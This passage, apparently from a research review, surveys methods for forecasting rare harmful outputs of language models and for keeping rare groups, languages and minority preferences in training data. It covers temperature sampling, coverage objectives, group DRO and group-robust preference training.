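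Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ tends to follow a straight line when plotted against ψ. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. If one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, the line predicts that one in 10,000 has a p of at least 4.6% and one in 100,000 has a p of at least about 13%.

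Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later ones. If a group sends one prompt in 1,000, a test set of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none of its prompts, and the forecast would then be based only on other people's prompts.

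Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, proved that a missing group of risky inputs biases the forecast downwards. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested. They propose training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but the training set presumably has to contain some of the rare inputs for it to work.

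Other methods estimate how often a single prompt leads to a bad answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and use importance weighting to correct for the substitution. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. Checking only one answer can make a prompt look safer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts when it gave its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Innocent rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a question in standard English may not apply to the same question in dialect.

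For still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse. The paper's own method had less bias, while an older one tended to overestimate the probabilities, which is safer if missing a real danger is the worse mistake. The paper tested only small models.

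Developers with access to real conversations can replay them with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new OpenAI models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. They used the replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these predictions with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a small factor of the real rate, but one was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. The researchers warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million.

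A million random conversations would include about 10,000 from a group that makes up 1% of users, but only about 100 from one that makes up 0.01%. A developer could replay more conversations from the rare group and use weights to correct for the oversampling, an approach already suggested for conversations likely to cause trouble. The developer would still need a way to recognise the group in the logs, and the logs will be missing people who stopped using the system because it served them badly.

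## Which selection methods keep rare cases, and what do they cost?

The most direct way to protect a rare group is to reserve a share of the training data for it. Developers can also favour variety, train for whichever group is doing worst, or give a group its own reward model. Each approach has worked in some tests, but most need information that developers often lack, such as which group each example came from.

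### Quotas and temperature sampling

A quota method sets each group's share of the data, then selects examples within each group, as DRoP does for image classes. Setting the shares first matters because scoring all groups together can unbalance even a balanced mix. This happened in Fan and Jaggi's multilingual runs, where the incoming text contained equal amounts of six languages.

For languages, developers often set the shares by temperature sampling. If language i has nᵢ tokens, its share of the training data is

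pᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

With α = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and with α = 0 all the shares are equal. Many papers instead give the temperature, 1/α. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), about a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also describes UniMax, a rule that divides the token budget evenly but limits the number of passes over any language's data. The table applies both rules to three languages and a budget of 1,000 billion tokens, with a UniMax limit of four passes.

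| Tokens available | Natural share | Share with α = 0.3 | Passes | Share under UniMax | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion | 90% | 56.8% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 90 billion | 9% | 28.5% | 3.2 | 36% | 4 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 14.7% | 14.7 | 4% | 4 |

The exponent varies a lot in practice. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses 0.3, which gives English 19.4% of the data in a set of 12 languages and 5.7% in a set of 200. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) uses a temperature of 1.21, equivalent to an exponent α of about 0.83, which lowers English only from 94.3% to 89.7% in a set of 11 languages.

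The danger is too many passes over a small dataset. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. The number of passes over the scarce text is

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is its share of training, D_total the training budget and D_target the amount of scarce text. An older rule of thumb says that about four passes are nearly as good as new text, but it comes from training in which all the data repeats. In mixtures, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20, because the plentiful source kept supplying fresh text. With too many passes, loss on the scarce text rose.

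Extra passes over the same text lose value well before they do harm. In Sedova and colleagues' formula, r passes over a text are worth 1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)) times that amount of fresh text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the results. If r₁ were 10, 15 passes would be worth 8.5 times that amount, and 30 passes only 10.5 times.

The 14.7 passes in the table are therefore close to the limit, and training twice as long with the same shares would raise them to 29. The limit may also be lower for a commercial model, since the best number of passes fell as models grew, and the largest model in the study had only 805 million parameters. A small trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because with a tenth of the budget the model would see the smallest language only 1.5 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives this as one reason small experiments with data mixtures mislead developers.

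Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the text it keeps. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web text by quality score with a broader set from about the top 10%. After training on 30 billion tokens, the lowest loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the narrow set and 2.33 with the broad one. A developer with little text in some language might also do better by accepting slightly worse documents than by repeating the best ones.

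The losses from temperature sampling fall mostly on speakers of high-resource languages. The Gamayun developers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Reducing α from 0.70 to 0.30 lowered perplexity on the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22 but raised it on one of the high-resource languages from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they decided not to boost the low-resource ones.

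Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on English and 25 to 400 other languages. They included the other languages either in natural proportions or with temperature sampling (α of about 0.3). English benchmark scores were 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with temperature sampling, even though English made up 40% of the data in both cases. The researchers suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which temperature sampling cuts back. This may not fully explain the gap, because loss on English text differed by at most 0.03. They also warn that text in very small languages is often noisy, and they recommend spending money on collecting and cleaning that text before spending money on rebalancing.

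*Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) adjusts each language's share during training instead of fixing α in advance. With Gemma 2 9B, nearly all the languages it oversampled were low-resource. Like any quota, this method requires a label for each example, and labels are much easier to get for languages than for dialects or unusual requests.

### Rewarding coverage

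Coverage methods don't need to know who wrote an example, only what it contains. A common objective is

F(S) = Σₖ ln(1 + cₖ)

where cₖ is the number of examples of kind k in the selected subset S. This is the rule behind the concept-based image method in *Mind the Tail*, with counts in place of concept strengths, so the first example of a kind adds 0.69 and the hundred-and-first only about 0.01.

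If each example belongs to only one kind, the largest gain always comes from adding an example of the kind with the fewest selected so far. Suppose a pool contains 9,000, 900 and 100 examples of three kinds, and the developer keeps 600. The method selects all 100 examples of the rarest kind and 250 of each of the others. A random subset of the same size would include about six of the rarest kind.

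The same rule can fill a dataset with junk. If the pool also contains 200 garbled examples, each unlike anything else, the method counts each one as a new kind that adds 0.69. It therefore takes all 200, which make up a third of the subset. Checking for similar examples nearby, as *Mind the Tail* does, removes most of them. The 100 examples of the rarest kind pass the check because they resemble one another. But a genuine request that appears only once has no close neighbours either, so the check can't distinguish it from junk.

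Wu and Ma (*Mapping the Concept Landscape*, 2026) use a different safeguard for captioned images. They break each caption into objects, actions and attributes, and score a concept higher if it is rare and appears alongside many others. Of two equally rare concepts, one linked to 20 others gets four times the initial score of one linked to only one. The method has a weakness it shares with selecting safety prompts by their features: only the first selected example of a concept earns any credit.

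For instruction data, *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* penalises redundancy instead of rewarding coverage. It looks for the subset that maximises

f(S) = Σ Rel(x) − λ Σ w(x, x′)

The first sum adds up each example's influence on a trusted target set. The second is over all pairs of selected examples, and w is essentially one plus the cosine between the pair's gradients. The objective is submodular, so an example adds less as the subset grows.

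Whether this method keeps rare examples depends on λ, as the worked example for influence scores shows. That pool had 950 majority examples scoring 0.955 and 50 rare ones scoring 0.145, so the top-scoring half contained no rare examples. If the examples within each group are identical and the cosine between the groups is still 0.1, each majority example in the subset lowers the value of adding another by 4λ, but that of adding a rare one by only 2.2λ. The method therefore starts adding rare examples once the subset has 0.45/λ more majority examples than rare ones.

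| λ | Majority examples kept | Rare examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 475 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 450 | 50 |

A random half would also contain about 25 rare examples. The penalty can therefore keep a group that selection by influence scores alone would remove, but a developer who tunes λ for the best average score has no particular reason to choose a value that keeps it.

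With 1,350 of 270,000 examples, the method's average scores on Mistral 7B matched or exceeded those of full-data training and beat those of LESS on tests of knowledge, reasoning and multilingual question answering. Its lead over LESS grew as the subset shrank. Most of the gain came from the redundancy penalty, and the rest came from synthetic examples, which the method generates for parts of the target that the selected examples don't cover. Neither the penalty nor the synthetic examples help a group that is missing from the target. QDIT's better results on the hardest tenth of prompts are still the most relevant evidence on difficult requests.

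In *DRIVE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use coverage to set weights, giving more weight to examples whose features are unlike those of the rest. In a simple illustration, this rule alone moved weight to the edges of the data and neglected the majority, so they added a penalty for straying far from equal weights. Every example keeps some weight, so no rare kind of example is lost completely. They tested the method on image and language models, mainly to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning.

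### Training for the worst-off group

Quotas and coverage decide what data the model sees. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, reacts to how well the model is learning from it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g for a model with parameters θ. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it at each step by e^(η × loss), and rescales the weights so they add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 1.2. With η = 0.5, the second group's weight rises to 60% after one step and, if the losses don't change, to 69% after two.

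*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested this on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA, and on MultiNLI, where a language model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. It grouped the MultiNLI examples by the correct answer and by whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "never". The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

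| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO barely helped on CelebA and MultiNLI when the models trained to convergence. A model that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the method has little left to correct, just as example weights lose their effect in long training. Group DRO with early stopping had worst-group accuracy 12 to 47 points higher than ordinary training to convergence, and average accuracy 1 to 4 points lower.

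Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the idea to preference training. Their method gives more weight to groups with a high cumulative loss and corrects for group size. It also adds the group's name to each prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. A developer who includes the group's name has to know each user's group after release as well as during training.

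In one study, researchers trained Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a method that adjusts each group's weight. The method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing group and narrowed the gap between groups. The second and fifth groups gained weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which a quota based on size alone would have missed because India and China had the least data. Simulations also support looking beyond size, since weighting by group size had no effect when the groups were equally large but had different preferences.

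However, the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one. People who chose a different answer had no influence, no matter how much weight their country received.

A high loss can also have causes that more weight won't fix. If the members of a group split evenly on every question, the usual preference loss for that group can't fall below 0.69, while the loss for a group whose members agree can get close to zero. The method would then keep shifting weight to the divided group, with little benefit to anyone. Ramesh and colleagues offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average, but leave open how to choose it.

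In more recent results, group weighting alone helped little. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trained two small models on simulated preferences, used clustering to find the groups, and changed the mix of groups at test time. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary preference training and 76.8% with group weighting. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was 83.4% with either method. Making the Qwen model robust to slight changes in the prompts helped more, raising its worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. Combining this with group weighting and a third component raised it to 81.7%.

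The third component allows for a fraction ρ of the preference labels going the other way. Ordinary preference training keeps pushing the model towards certainty about the labelled winner. With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence. This leaves some room for disagreement without requiring the developer to decide which labels are mistakes.

### Finding the groups from people's choices

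In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) don't need group labels, but they need several choices from each person. They start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, they train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, at each step improving it for the group whose reward model currently gives it the lowest score.

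One experiment showed why a single reward model is a problem by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers of users, the reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the second group's, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained chatbot to the original Tulu 2 7B. Each pair lists the majority's figure first, then the minority's.

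| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward model, equal data | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| MaxMin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Compared with the first row, MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the MaxMin models seem to have trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the minority gained only 2 to 8 points. The test had just 50 prompts, so the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Chakraborty and colleagues also set the algorithm to look for two groups, and the data contained exactly two, with 30 training users in each. A real minority of three people in a thousand might not form a cluster.

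The method also takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning, and competing goals can make training unstable (*MPO*, 2025). *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) does not change the example weights. It compares each response's reward with the rewards typical of its preference group, so a response that a minority likes can count as good even if its reward is below the average for all responses.

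### Keeping the disagreements

The comparisons that ordinary filters discard may be the most useful for building a reward model for one community. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general reward model and one country's comparisons from PRISM. It keeps the comparisons on which the general model disagrees with the person, those that filtering by agreement would discard.

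They then reduce the weight of the strongest disagreements. In the basic version, a choice that the general model gives a 50% probability counts in full, one at 40% has a weight of 0.67, and one at 10% has a weight of 0.11. The table shows the accuracy of a small OpenAssistant reward model, averaged over seven countries.

| Training data | All of a country's comparisons | Those on which the general model disagrees |
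|---|---|---|
| None, general model only | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtered and weighted, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on disagreements gave overall accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the model learned to contradict the general model. Adding the weights fixed this and kept much of the gain on disputed comparisons.

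Oh and colleagues prefer the tuned settings, which have the highest overall accuracy. Tuning added 0.7 points overall but lost 12 points on the disputed comparisons, leaving the model little better on them than ordinary training, so a community with unusual tastes might not share that preference. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on disputed comparisons as a possible sign of bias, and some of those comparisons will be mistakes. But the weighting, like Adaptive-DPO's, can't separate sincere choices from misclicks.

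The study compared its filtered set with a random set of the same size, a control that many other studies lack. With 58% of the comparisons and the same weighting, average accuracy was 63.7% for the filtered set and 60.3% for the random one, so the benefit came from which comparisons the filter kept. The benefit didn't carry over to a larger reward model, Tülu 3 8B, where accuracy was 62.9% with all comparisons, 63.0% with weighting alone, and 61.4% to 61.8% with filtering and weighting. All the training data was in English, even for Mexico, Chile and Israel, and the study trained reward models but didn't use them to train a chatbot.

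### When nobody offers the preferred answer

All the preference methods assume that people can choose an answer they want, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they often can't. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, a common way to collect preferences, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer reflecting traditional values or none reflecting a concern for security.

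Weighting and filtering can't recover a preference that the comparisons never tested. In one study, researchers instead asked a single model for four answers that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%. All four training methods tested then learned these preferences better, and one model with this prompt beat ordinary sampling from 21 models. The change is easy to make, but the developer has to make it before collecting the data.

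### Needs and costs compared

| Method | What it needs | Effect on average performance | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas and temperature sampling | A group label for each example | Up to 7.5 points lower on English tests | Images, multilingual pretraining |
| Concept coverage | A tool that detects concepts, and a check for junk | Usually better than a random subset | Mainly images |
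| Influence with a redundancy penalty | A trusted target set and gradients for the whole pool | Matched full data on one model | Instruction tuning |
| Group DRO | Group labels and early stopping or strong regularisation | 1 to 4 points lower | Images, sentence classification |
| Group-robust preference training | Group labels, also in the prompt | Little change in TPO's tests | Preference training of small models |
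| A reward model per group, worst group first | Repeated choices from each person, and more computing | No loss in a small simulated test | Preference training with simulated users |
| Keeping disagreements | Group labels and a general reward model | From 1.5 points lower to 1.3 higher | Reward models only |

These losses aren't directly comparable, because the baselines and tests differ. The need for labels is often the bigger obstacle. For known types of rare harm, a minimum number of examples per type is probably the best place to start, because developers can define the types and preventing serious injury justifies a small drop in average performance. Selecting for coverage suits unusual requests better, since it doesn't require a list of them. For minority tastes, it helps to record which choices came from the same person, so that developers can later look for consistent groups. None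 of these preference methods yet has a published test in which real members of a minority used the finished chatbot and said whether it served them better.
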